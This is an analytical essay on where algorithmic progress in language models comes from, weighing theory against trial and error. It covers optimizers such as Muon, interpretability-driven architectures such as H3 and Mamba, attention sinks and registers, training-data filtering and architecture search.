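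These results cast some doubt on the norm-based explanation but are consistent with a weaker one, that Muon helps by stopping a few strong directions from dominating the update. Kaon and Freon both do this too, and Jordan had noticed such dominance when he inspected updates in transformers. Deleting the strongest 5% of directions worked better than plain gradient descent but worse than Muon. Shumaylov and colleagues suggest that Muon works because its steps are close to the best size. Khona and colleagues found that exact orthogonalization gave a slightly lower loss than Muon's approximation.

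Muon therefore resembles batch normalization, where a theory led to a successful method but may have been wrong about why it worked. Theory deserves more credit for Muon than for batch normalization, because it supplied both the operation and a practical way to compute it.

### How much Muon saves

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers, tuning each one separately. Matrix-based optimizers such as Muon reached the same loss 1.3 to 1.4 times faster than AdamW in models with about 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues attribute the twofold speedups claimed in many earlier papers largely to poorly tuned baselines.

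Other studies disagree about the size of the gain and how it changes with model size. *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) reports that Muon needed 48–52% of AdamW's compute and that the advantage grew slightly with size. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that two other optimizers, AdEMAMix and MARS, were well ahead of the rest at 720 million parameters. Wen and colleagues think differences in batch size and tuning explain much of the disagreement with their own results.

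Muon's computational overhead also depends on batch size. For a matrix whose smaller side is m, five rounds of orthogonalization add at most about 5m/B to the arithmetic of training that layer, where B is the number of tokens per batch. At a width of 768 and 524,288 tokens per batch, this upper bound is 0.7%. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) used only 4,096 tokens per batch, so at a width of 384 the bound is 47%.

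In their tests on two small language models, Muon's loss was 5% and 7% lower than AdamW's after the same amount of data. AdamW did better for the same training time, because the optimizer took more than half of Muon's time on their single chip. Limited tuning also hurt Muon more. With one setting drawn at random from 23, Muon's average loss during training was 13.7% worse than with its best setting, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. The overhead is much smaller in large-scale training, and *Gram Newton-Schulz* puts Muon's orthogonalization step at 2–17% of total training time.

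Khona and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW on models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active per token. Muon had a lower training loss and remained effective in batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. With Muon at twice AdamW's batch size, the largest model had a higher average coding score than with AdamW (63.5% against 59.0%) but a lower average mathematics score (80.8% against 84.0%). Larger batches let a laboratory use more chips at once, which saves time but does not in itself reduce the number of operations.

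Developers have nevertheless adopted Muon. Moonshot used a variant to train Kimi K2 in 2025, and Shumaylov and colleagues cite a 2026 DeepSeek report among the successes of such optimizers at scale. PyTorch, a widely used software library, includes Muon with three rules for scaling its learning rate. One comes from Bernstein's theory, but the default is Jordan's original rule.

If Muon's gain is between 1.1× and 2×, adding it to the reconstruction's 3,360× would make it account for 1% to 8% of the total on a log scale. Even if theory got full credit for Muon, the split between understanding and trial and error would therefore depend more on how one judges the transformer.

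### The argument that a theory is emerging

Simon and colleagues expect a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory that would include hyperparameter transfer and predict the average behaviour of training much as physics predicts the behaviour of a gas. Their evidence comes from simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories of settings such as the learning rate, and patterns that recur across very different systems.

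They concede that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They argue that it matters partly for what it could do, such as reduce tuning and speed up training, and partly for the uses it already has. Among these they name hyperparameter transfer, theoretically motivated optimizers, methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, and scaling laws. Scaling laws count as understanding only if measurement does.

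They also compare deep learning to the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics, and to the aeroplane, which inventors developed partly by trial and error before aerodynamic theory made better aircraft possible. Both comparisons are fair, but they better support the claim that theory will contribute in the future than the claim that it already has. Theory could have produced little of the gain up to 2023 and still produce much more later. muP is better evidence for this than Muon, because muP's derivation specified the scaling rules and later experiments largely confirmed them.

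## Architectures designed after inspecting trained models

The designers of muP reasoned about idealised networks. Other researchers inspect trained networks, and some change the architecture because of what they find. Potts credits a mechanism called the induction head with improving state space models, and "register tokens" with improving vision transformers. In both cases the finding came before the design change, but neither change saved much training compute. Most of the benefit came when running the models.

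### Induction heads

If a text mentions Harry Potter and later contains "Harry" again, "Potter" is a good guess for the next word. An induction head is an attention head that produces this kind of prediction. It attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes that token more likely as the next output. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which copies into each token some information about the token before it. The induction head can use this information to find the "Potter" that came after "Harry" when "Harry" appears again. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

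Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also gained most of their capacity for in-context learning, the ability to pick up patterns from the input without any change to the model's parameters. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when this ability improved. The researchers argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. Their evidence is causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones.

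Later work supports them on somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off all the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance on artificial sequences to chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. A theory of how the heads form also came later, in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025).

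### Why early state space models could not recall

A state space model is a kind of recurrent network with a linear step:

x(t) = A x(t−1) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Here u is the input, x the state and y the output. Because the step is linear, training can process a whole sequence in parallel, and the compute grows roughly as N log N for N tokens instead of N². The state stays the same size during generation, whereas a transformer must store keys and values for every earlier token.

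In early versions, A, B and C were the same at every step, so an input from k steps ago reached the output multiplied by C A^k B, whatever that input was. Recall requires weighing tokens by their content, but the layer could weigh them only by their age.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) tested two-layer models on two small tasks taken from work on induction heads. In the first, the model must repeat whatever followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the second, it sees pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and must give the number paired with a letter when that letter appears again.

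| Model | Marker task | Pair recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

They concluded that the older models lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular event and comparing tokens with each other. They designed H3 to supply both:

output = Q ⊙ diag(shift(K) ⊙ V)

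Q, K and V are projections of the input, as in attention, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. "Shift" is a state space model that holds the last few tokens, and "diag" is one that can hold information for the rest of the sequence. Suppose the text contains "a 3" and later "a" again. When the 3 arrives, the shift model still holds the "a", so the first multiplication passes the 3 to the diag model, which stores it. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication outputs the 3.

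The diagnosis also led to better results on real text. With about 125 million parameters, Gated State Spaces had a perplexity of 24.0, H3 21.0 and a transformer 20.6, so H3 closed 3.0 of the 3.4 points between Gated State Spaces and the transformer. Adding two attention layers brought H3 to 19.6, better than the transformer, but it also brought Gated State Spaces to 19.8, so the purpose-built layer seems to add very little once a model has a little attention.

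### From Hyena to Based and Mamba

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3 into an alternating series of gates and long convolutions. It compared several ways of building the convolutions on recall and reasoning tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". The researchers thus chose the design partly by trial and error, using tests that interpretability had helped them choose. With 355 million parameters, Hyena almost matched a GPT-style transformer (a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1) using 18% fewer operations, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2.

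That gain did not hold up against a better transformer. Simran Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, gave the transformer rotary encoding and SwiGLU, and found that the convolution models were up to 2.1 perplexity points worse. Tokens that completed a word pair already seen in the same text made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the gap. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted these tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

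The H3 team had identified the right ability, but its toy tasks were too easy. Each sequence had one question, at a fixed position, and the vocabulary was small, while real text requires many recalls at varying distances. Simran Arora and colleagues wrote a harder version of the task, and hybrids that used attention selectively closed up to 97.4% of the gap on real text.

The same group then built Based. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a recurrent model needs a state that grows in proportion to the length of the text to solve the harder recall task. A fixed-size memory therefore can't fully replace attention, and designers have to decide how much recall to give up. Based combines a low-compute approximation of attention over the whole text with exact attention over a window of about 64 tokens.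 The group chose 64 because the chips took about as long to process a window of 16.

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, went after the fixed matrices directly. They let B, C and the size of each time step depend on the current token, so the model can select what to keep. In the simplest case, their formulas reduce to

h(t) = (1 − g(t)) × h(t−1) + g(t) × x(t)

where g(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. This is the tied gate of Highway Networks, applied across time instead of across layers. On a task that scatters the tokens to memorise among filler, the older state space layer scored 18.3%, and the same network with selection scored 97.0%. H3 scored 57.0%. On an induction task, a small Mamba trained on 256 tokens still made no errors at a million.

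Simran Arora and colleagues compared the designs at about 1.3 billion parameters, training each on the same 10 billion tokens.

| Model | Perplexity | Average score on three recall tasks | Tokens generated per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 7.26 | 50.5 | 1.0 |
| Based | 7.43 | 28.6 | 24.3 |
| Mamba | 7.48 | 22.3 | 25.7 |

Gu and Dao's own scaling curves were more favorable to Mamba and showed it matching a strong transformer at up to 1.3 billion parameters. But matching the transformer adds nothing to the log total. Mamba saves time and memory when generating text.

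### The dispute over credit

H3 set off the forum argument about whether advances from interpretability last as models grow. The original post relied on the H3 team's statement that the work on induction heads had motivated their tasks. In a later discussion of Mamba, an AI safety researcher pointed out that studying models on toy tasks was an old idea, and that Gu and Dao had not used the measurements Olsson and colleagues developed. The researcher still thought this line of work was the best argument that interpretability makes AI more capable.

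Olsson and colleagues gave designers a reason to work on recall, which was probably more useful than the task itself. The toy tasks are older. Researchers were testing recurrent networks on associative recall by 2014, and a version of Mamba's copying task dates from 2019. But designers had many toy tasks to choose from, and some were poor guides. State space models already dominated Long Range Arena, a well-known set of long-sequence tests, while they trailed badly on language.

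The claim that such gains don't last has held up less well. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0, both from 2025, replace most attention layers with Mamba-2 layers, and NVIDIA kept the combination in its Nemotron 3 family. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses another recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet, in three quarters of its layers. All of these models keep some attention, as expected from the proof about fixed-size memory. They show that these recurrent layers scale, but not how much the study of induction heads contributed, since Gated DeltaNet comes largely from research on linear attention.

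### How Mamba recalls

Aryaman Arora, Rathi, Potts and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, looked inside small versions of these models. They gave each model a list of pairs, corrupted the letter it needed to answer correctly, then restored the original internal signal at one position at a time to see which positions brought back the right answer.

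In transformers and Based, performance recovered when the team restored the signal at the number after the letter, as induction predicts, because the number should carry information about which letter came before it. In Mamba, performance usually recovered only when they restored the signal at the final question. The team traced the difference to Mamba's short convolution, a small filter that mixes each token with the three before it. Mamba could not learn the task without the filter, but a filter covering two tokens was enough. In most of the successful models, the filter passed the letter's information to the next letter in the list, an unusual form of induction. The state space layer handled only the retrieval.

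This result shifts some of the credit from selection, which Gu and Dao presented as their main advance, to Mamba's short convolution. Mamba's block builds on H3, whose designers included a shift part to remember recent tokens, and that part acts as a short convolution. Olsson and colleagues had also found that a one-layer transformer can learn induction if it gets a convolution two tokens long. So the short convolution, the part of Mamba closest to the interpretability findings, performs the half of the task that those findings describe.

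The evidence comes from tiny models and artificial data, and a second task, where related items need not be neighbours, was an exception. Mamba scored 93.4% on that task without any convolution and learned ordinary two-layer induction. H3 itself failed the harder pair-recall task, and its probability for the right answer always stayed below 2%.

### Attention sinks and registers

Because attention weights add up to 1, an induction head that finds no earlier "Harry" still has to attend to something. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that language models put this spare attention on the first few tokens, which it called attention sinks.

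"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" tried to explain a practical failure. To process an endless stream of text, a developer might keep only the most recent 1,024 tokens in memory, but the model breaks down once the first tokens drop out. On a long book, Llama-2-13B reached a perplexity of 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 reduced the perplexity to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning.

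The first fix was to keep the four initial tokens, which ran up to 22 times faster than recomputing the window at each step. The team then trained small models with one learned token at the start of every text, and found that this token alone was enough. Both fixes followed directly from the diagnosis. Neither saved training compute, since with four initial tokens kept, models trained with the learned token had practically the same perplexity (18.02) as models trained without it (18.05).

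Another remedy changes the softmax itself by adding 1 to the denominator:

weight = e^s / (1 + Σ e^s)

If a head can attend to only two tokens and both score −5, the usual softmax gives each a weight of 0.5. This version gives each less than 0.01, so the head can ignore both almost entirely. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, from 2025, replace the 1 with a learned value for each head.

Something similar happens in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Darcet and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), linked abnormally large internal values to redundant patches that the model was using for its own calculations. They added blank tokens, called registers, for the model to use instead. According to *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), registers maintain or improve accuracy and make the model's internal maps of the image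 easier to interpret.

Four registers add less than 2% to the compute, and *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer, includes four by default. The diagnosis didn't determine how many to use. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reproduced most of the effect of four registers with a single register added after training.

### A gate that came out of a sweep

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 variants of attention, most of them with gates in different places, and only then analysed why the best one worked. That variant multiplies each head's output by values between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token, so the gate can suppress the output when it isn't useful.

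| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On the output, separate for each head | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 5.820 |

The shared gate leaves much of the sink in place but still delivers 85% of the improvement in perplexity, so removing the sink can't be the main reason for the lower loss. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the gate helps by adding a nonlinearity between two matrices in each head. Without it, the two act as a single, more limited matrix. The sink may matter more for long inputs. After the team extended the models' context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark and the ungated model scored 31.7.

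These models had 15 billion parameters, with about 2.5 billion active per token. By the Chinchilla formula, the best gate's gain is equivalent to about 2× the compute, but this conversion is very rough because the formula was fitted to other data. In a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, gating lowered perplexity only from 6.180 to 6.130, a gain of about 1.1×. The gate also kept training stable at a learning rate where one ungated model diverged.

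Qiu and colleagues found their gate by search, but they were not the first to try one. They cite a 2023 study in which Bondarenko and colleagues gated attention to remove extreme values that make models hard to compress. The study's title includes the phrase "helping attention heads do nothing". Reflection likewise added its gate to Beam after noticing extreme values. The gate looks more like a product of diagnosis if the credit goes to the first proposal, and more like a product of search if it goes to the experiments that showed the gate was worth having in a large language model.

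## Selecting better training data

A developer can also change the text a network learns from without changing the network itself. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes a lot of spam, menus and gibberish. Developers therefore filter it, and a model trained on better text answers more test questions correctly for the same amount of compute. An analyst who knows only a model's score, release date and compute would count the improvement as algorithmic progress.

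In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on several public text collections. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, their collection of educational pages, scored 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. A model trained on the next best collection needed about 300 billion tokens to reach a similar score. Each token takes the same compute in both runs, so on this one test the better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 8.

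The same text can look worse when measured by loss. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were generally worse at predicting ordinary web pages than models trained on FineWeb, the larger collection it came from. Loss on the training text is no better a measure. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) points out that easy text gives a low loss whatever its quality. Estimates based on loss, such as those by Ho and colleagues and by Gundlach and colleagues, therefore probably miss much of the gain from better data.

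### How a filter is made

Penedo and colleagues call the design of FineWeb "primarily empirical". They calculated more than 50 simple statistics, such as average line length, for a good and a bad sample of web text. Where the two samples differed, they inspected the distributions and chose a threshold. This gave them 16 candidate rules. They then trained models on 28 billion tokens of filtered text and kept the three rules that raised benchmark scores most.

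| Remove a page if | Text removed |
|---|---|
| At most 12% of its lines end in punctuation | 10.1% |
| At least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines | 12.5% |
| At least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters | 3.7% |

Together the three rules removed about 22% of the text and raised the average score by about 1%. The whole project involved training more than 70 models and took an estimated 80,000 hours of GPU time.

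For FineWeb-Edu they trained a classifier instead. A large language model graded 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the classifier, a much smaller model, was trained to predict those grades, which made it practical to score all 15 trillion tokens. After trying several thresholds, the team kept pages with a grade of at least 3, about 9% of the text. In a longer comparison, the score on MMLU rose from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of science questions, from 46% to 57%.

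*TBDFiltering* (2026) reports a similar test of a newer filter. Models trained on 172 billion tokens of filtered text beat models trained on randomly chosen text across eight tasks. It is unclear whether the new filter also beats FineWeb-Edu's method, because the two used different language models to grade the pages.

### Six years of data against six years of recipes

In September 2026 Patel and Han published an experiment that separates the two kinds of progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public model recipe (architecture, optimizer and training settings) and one public text collection. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The latest, Ultra-FineWeb, has about a trillion English tokens that classifiers picked out of FineWeb. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025)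 also describes a less compute-intensive way to check how newly selected text affects a model.

Patel and Han trained combinations of these at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they varied the model's size to find the best split between parameters and data. They kept the tokenizer and context length fixed. They scored the models on OLMES, which averages ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. To calculate a gain, they found the smallest budget at which the newer recipe or collection matched the older one's score.

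| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 12.0× | 1.51× | 66% |
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× | 34% |

Patel and Han say data contributed 3.24 times as much as recipes (12.0 divided by 3.7). On a logarithmic scale, data contributed 1.9 times as much.

The log shares are calculated as if the gains multiply, which would give a total of 44×. But when Patel and Han changed the recipe and the collection together, they measured a gain of only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. They nevertheless concluded that the two effects are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and collection at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variance in the scores.

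These results are compatible because an additive fit can explain most of the variance even when the combined compute gain is only about a third of what the separate gains imply. Relative to the oldest recipe and data collection, the log gains are 1.31 for the newest recipe alone, 2.48 for the newest data alone and 2.71 for both. The separate gains add up to 3.79, so overlap removes more than a quarter of the expected total. The best additive fit to the four combinations of oldest and newest still explains 94% of their variance, because most of the variation comes from the large difference between the old and new data.

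The two calculations also use different compute budgets. The newest pair matches the oldest pair's score with about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a good recipe or good text might help less at that budget than at the one used for the 49 combinations. Each of those combinations was trained only once, so noise accounts for some of the unexplained 12%.

The overlap makes the shares less certain, but data has the larger share either way. Its share of the 15× is 52% if the whole overlap is subtracted from the gain from data, and 92% if it is subtracted from the gain from recipes.

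Both the oldest and newest recipes are transformers, and every model was sized well for its compute budget. The comparison therefore leaves out the move from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla correction, the two largest items in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. The 3.7× comes from later changes such as rotary encoding, gated activations and better optimizers.

Patel and Han give several caveats. The largest budget was very small, and some recipe changes may help only in larger models or with longer inputs. They tuned little apart from the learning rate, so they consider the recipe gains more uncertain than their error bars indicate. The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with multiple-choice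 questions in ordinary English. A coding test might well have reversed the order.

They also think that compute savings are the wrong measure for much of the work on models, because its main contribution was to make very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits. Instability and memory limits are rarely a problem in small runs, so the 3.7× figure includes little of the benefit of solving them.

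### Is most algorithmic progress data progress?

Beren Millidge had suggested almost the same experiment in 2025, with architectures and data from 2022 and 2025, and said he would bet heavily on the data. He argued that forecasters should divide progress into compute, algorithms and data instead of calling everything except compute "algorithmic". His main example was Qwen3, a Chinese model that is much better than Meta's Llama 2 despite a nearly identical architecture and training setup. He attributed almost all the improvement to Qwen3's larger and better-targeted data. He offered this as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence.

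Millidge argues in part that developers choose training data to suit the benchmarks. Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2's was mostly ordinary web pages. He suspects that Llama 2 would do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests for that. If he is right, some of the measured gain from better data comes from its closer match to the benchmarks, and the gain would differ on other tests.

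One reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues' earlier total of 6,930× explained all but a factor of 3 of the 22,000× without data, which would seem to leave very little for data to explain. The reader added that both numbers depend on loss, which better data may hardly affect. A co-author replied that the team had never claimed that data fills the gap, or that their result explains improvements in capabilities more broadly.

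Byrnes largely accepts Millidge's view. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he reasons that companies would not spend billions of dollars a year on text from human experts unless the text improved their best models. His rough guess of 8× from better data in nanochat is fairly close to the 12× that Patel and Han later measured.

Comparisons between finished models are much harder to interpret. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, notes that DeepMind's Gopher matched the score of two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter saw no algorithm in Gopher's paper that obviously explained this. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books. Better data or undisclosed methods could explain the result, and nobody in the discussion had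 an experiment that could distinguish them.

### Larger budgets need less filtering

The gain from filtering may also shrink as models grow. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied five standard filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The loosest kept about half of the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on the full sample and on each filtered version, often repeating the text many times, and measured the loss on three cleaner collections.

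At low budgets, the unfiltered text was the worst choice. But models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training, did better with it than with text from any of the five filters. Larger models could even learn from damaged text. Adding pages with their words in random order eventually improved a 330-million-parameter model, except at the largest amount, where training stopped before the model caught up with the one trained without them. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", so a model can learn that the two words are related.

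Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can handle good and bad text in separate components, while a small one has to compromise between the two. They support this with a theorem about a very simple linear model, and they present the theorem as an explanation after the fact.

Unfiltered text wins partly because a strict filter leaves so little text that a large model soon stops learning anything new from it. Starting with more raw text delays this, so the unfiltered text takes longer to pull ahead. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook one of the stricter filters after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. Extrapolating to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the team estimates that unfiltered text would win at about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for current leading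 training runs. They still expect filtering to help when compute is limited.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* covers a more practical range of compute budgets. It found that the best filter keeps about 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOP and 30% at 10²³, even when no model reads the same text twice. Its method kept a clear advantage over older filters from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP.

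The trend still affects how much of the credit goes to data. Forethought cites data filtering as a possible example of a gain that shrinks with scale. If the 12× gain from data fell to 4× at larger budgets and the 3.7× gain from recipes stayed the same, data's share of the combined gain, measured on a log scale, would fall from 66% to 51%.

### What prompted the successful filters

Filter designers usually start with intuitions about good text and use benchmark scores to choose which to keep. The classifier behind DCLM-Baseline, a leading public dataset, selects pages that resemble simple explanations from Reddit and examples of instructions with answers. Its designers found this combination by testing a series of hand-picked candidates. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compares several possible standards for good text, using language models with 7 billion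 parameters.

| What the filter looks for | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|
| No filter | 56.0 |
| Computer code from GitHub | 52.3 |
| English Wikipedia | 55.9 |
| Reddit explanations and instruction examples | 60.2 |
| Mathematics exercises | 60.4 |
| Examples from 39 other benchmarks | 60.9 |

Few people would have predicted that pages resembling mathematics exercises would help so much more than pages resembling Wikipedia. A small language model identified the desired pages more accurately than a simple word-based classifier (82.4% against 75.4%), but training on the text it selected produced a slightly worse model.

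The last row of the table is for BETR, which makes the usual target explicit by choosing pages similar to benchmark questions. When BETR aimed at the ten benchmarks used for evaluation, it needed 1.8 to 2.8 times less compute than existing filters and 4.7 times less than training on unfiltered data. The gain over unfiltered data ranged from 1.8× to 10.4× depending on the test. But on a separate set of tests, this version scored 44.2, while DCLM-Baseline scored 46.3. An average over familiar benchmarks can therefore overstate how much a filter improves a model in general.

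Diagnosis did contribute to FineWeb at one point. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots of Common Crawl and were surprised that this barely improved their model. To find out why, they trained one model on what remained of an old snapshot and another on what they had removed. The second model did better. They inspected the text and found that what remained had more adverts, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. They then removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, which worked much better. They used both deduplicated versions of the old snapshot, one as the good sample and one as the bad, to choose their filter rules.

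The educational filter also began with a reason, since earlier work had recommended training on educational text. The team told the grading model to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. But they could not have worked out from either reason which threshold to use or how large the gain would be. Some of the gain from filtering should be credited to understanding, though most of the evidence points to search, of a kind that AI agents could also run. If understanding gets no credit for the gain from data, it could account for at most 34% of the combined log gain in Patel and Han's separate estimates, even if every change to the recipe had come from theory.

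### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Data attribution is a more direct way to find useful text. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes it as tracing a model's prediction back to its training data by scoring each training example's effect on that prediction. A developer can then select the examples whose scores suggest they help with a chosen task.

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, did this with a datamodel, a formula that predicts a trained model's loss from the list of examples it learned from. In the simplest form, the prediction is a sum:

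predicted loss on the task = θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if example i is in the training set and 0 if it isn't, and θᵢ is that example's estimated effect. In principle, one could estimate the effects by training many models on random subsets and comparing their losses. Engstrom and colleagues used an approximation that needs much less compute, then chose the k examples with the lowest θᵢ. The sum treats each effect as fixed, so two copies of a useful page both count in full even though the second may add very little.

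Researchers used a datamodel to select text from about 217 million passages to help with three tasks: completing a passage, answering questions about a text and answering trivia questions. On a wide range of other tests, the resulting models performed as well as models trained on randomly selected text with twice the compute. Selecting text for its resemblance to supposedly high-quality sources did no better than random selection. A person would probably have thrown away some of the datamodel's choices for the reading task, such as an advert for leather sofas and a string of nearly identical sentences about adventurers.

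A gain of 2× is comparable to most estimates for Muon. But a ranking of passages doesn't show why the sofa advert helps, so this use of attribution is closer to systematic measurement than to understanding. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should go further and identify the properties that make text useful. Researchers could then use those properties to filter other collections with little compute, instead of relying on a ranking that applies only to the run it was made for.

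Their best example is an attempt by Coalson and colleagues to make a small model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest attribution scores cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents cut it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The team found that the document scores mixed common function words, isolated odd tokens in harmless text, and toxic passages. By penalising only about 2% of the tokens during training, they cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. They based this change on their diagnosis, but the benefit was safer output, and they did not report any saving in compute.

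The compute needed to calculate such scores is the main obstacle to wider use. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) says that this has limited their use in large models, and that relying on them too heavily can make the data less varied. Matlin and colleagues want comparisons that count all the compute that attribution uses to find a filter and give simpler methods the same amount. They ran no such experiment themselves, and they accept that their position fails if attribution can't outperform the simpler methods in such comparisons.

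## Search run by programs and AI agents

People chose the candidate rules for FineWeb and used experiments to select the best ones. In automated search, a program chooses the candidates too, so this method comes closest to trial and error without human insight. But people still decide what the program may try, and that decision has often mattered more than the search.

### How architecture search works

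Neural architecture search needs a set of allowed designs (the search space), a way to score them and a rule for choosing which to try next. If a network has six layers and four possible operations per layer, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, possible designs. Fully training every design would take too much compute, so the score usually comes from briefly training a smaller version of the network.

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to propose designs for others, rewarding it when a proposal scored well. After 12,800 image classifiers, it had found one that rivalled the best human designs on CIFAR-10. Evolutionary search uses random mutation instead. In a 2018 version by Esteban Real and colleagues, also at Google, the program kept a population of 100 designs and repeated four steps:

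1. Draw 25 designs at random and take the best as the parent.
2. Copy the parent with one random change, such as a different operation.
3. Train the copy, score it and add it to the population.
4. Discard the oldest design.

When the search discards the oldest design instead of the worst, a design that scored well because of one lucky training run soon disappears unless its descendants also score well.

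A search method can be tested against picking designs at random from the same space. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar ran this test on the space used by DARTS, a leading search method. Random search reached a perplexity of 55.5 on a small language dataset, compared with 55.7 for DARTS, and an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.76%. Another group found that several leading methods did no better on average than random sampling. The people who defined these spaces had already excluded most of the bad designs.

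The same caution applies to EfficientNet, which accounts for 15% of the log gain in image recognition between 2012 and 2019. Its search arranged building blocks that people had designed for earlier mobile networks, and its designers then scaled up the resulting network using a rule they had devised themselves.

Search achieves much less when humans give it much less help. In 2020 Real and colleagues let a program assemble whole learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. Using evolutionary search, it rediscovered two-layer networks trained by backpropagation. This was impressive for a blind process, but human designers had developed such networks decades earlier.

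### Swish, Primer and Lion

Three searches at Google produced components that developers of later models used.

| Result | What the program combined | Reported benefit | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish (2017) | Simple functions of one or two numbers | 0.9 points more accuracy on ImageNet in a mobile network | EfficientNet, and SwiGLU in many language models |
| Primer (2021) | Basic operations, starting from a transformer | 4× less compute at 500 million parameters | Squared ReLU in NVIDIA's Nemotron models |
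| Lion (2023) | 45 mathematical functions, starting from AdamW | Up to 5× less compute for training on a large image collection | The language model MPT-7B |

Swish is the most widely used of the three, but people had proposed the same function before the search found it. It also does little for a transformer by itself, and did slightly worse than plain ReLU in Shazeer's comparison. The gate, which was a human idea, accounted for 78% of the improvement from plain ReLU to SwiGLU, and Swish accounted for the other 22%.

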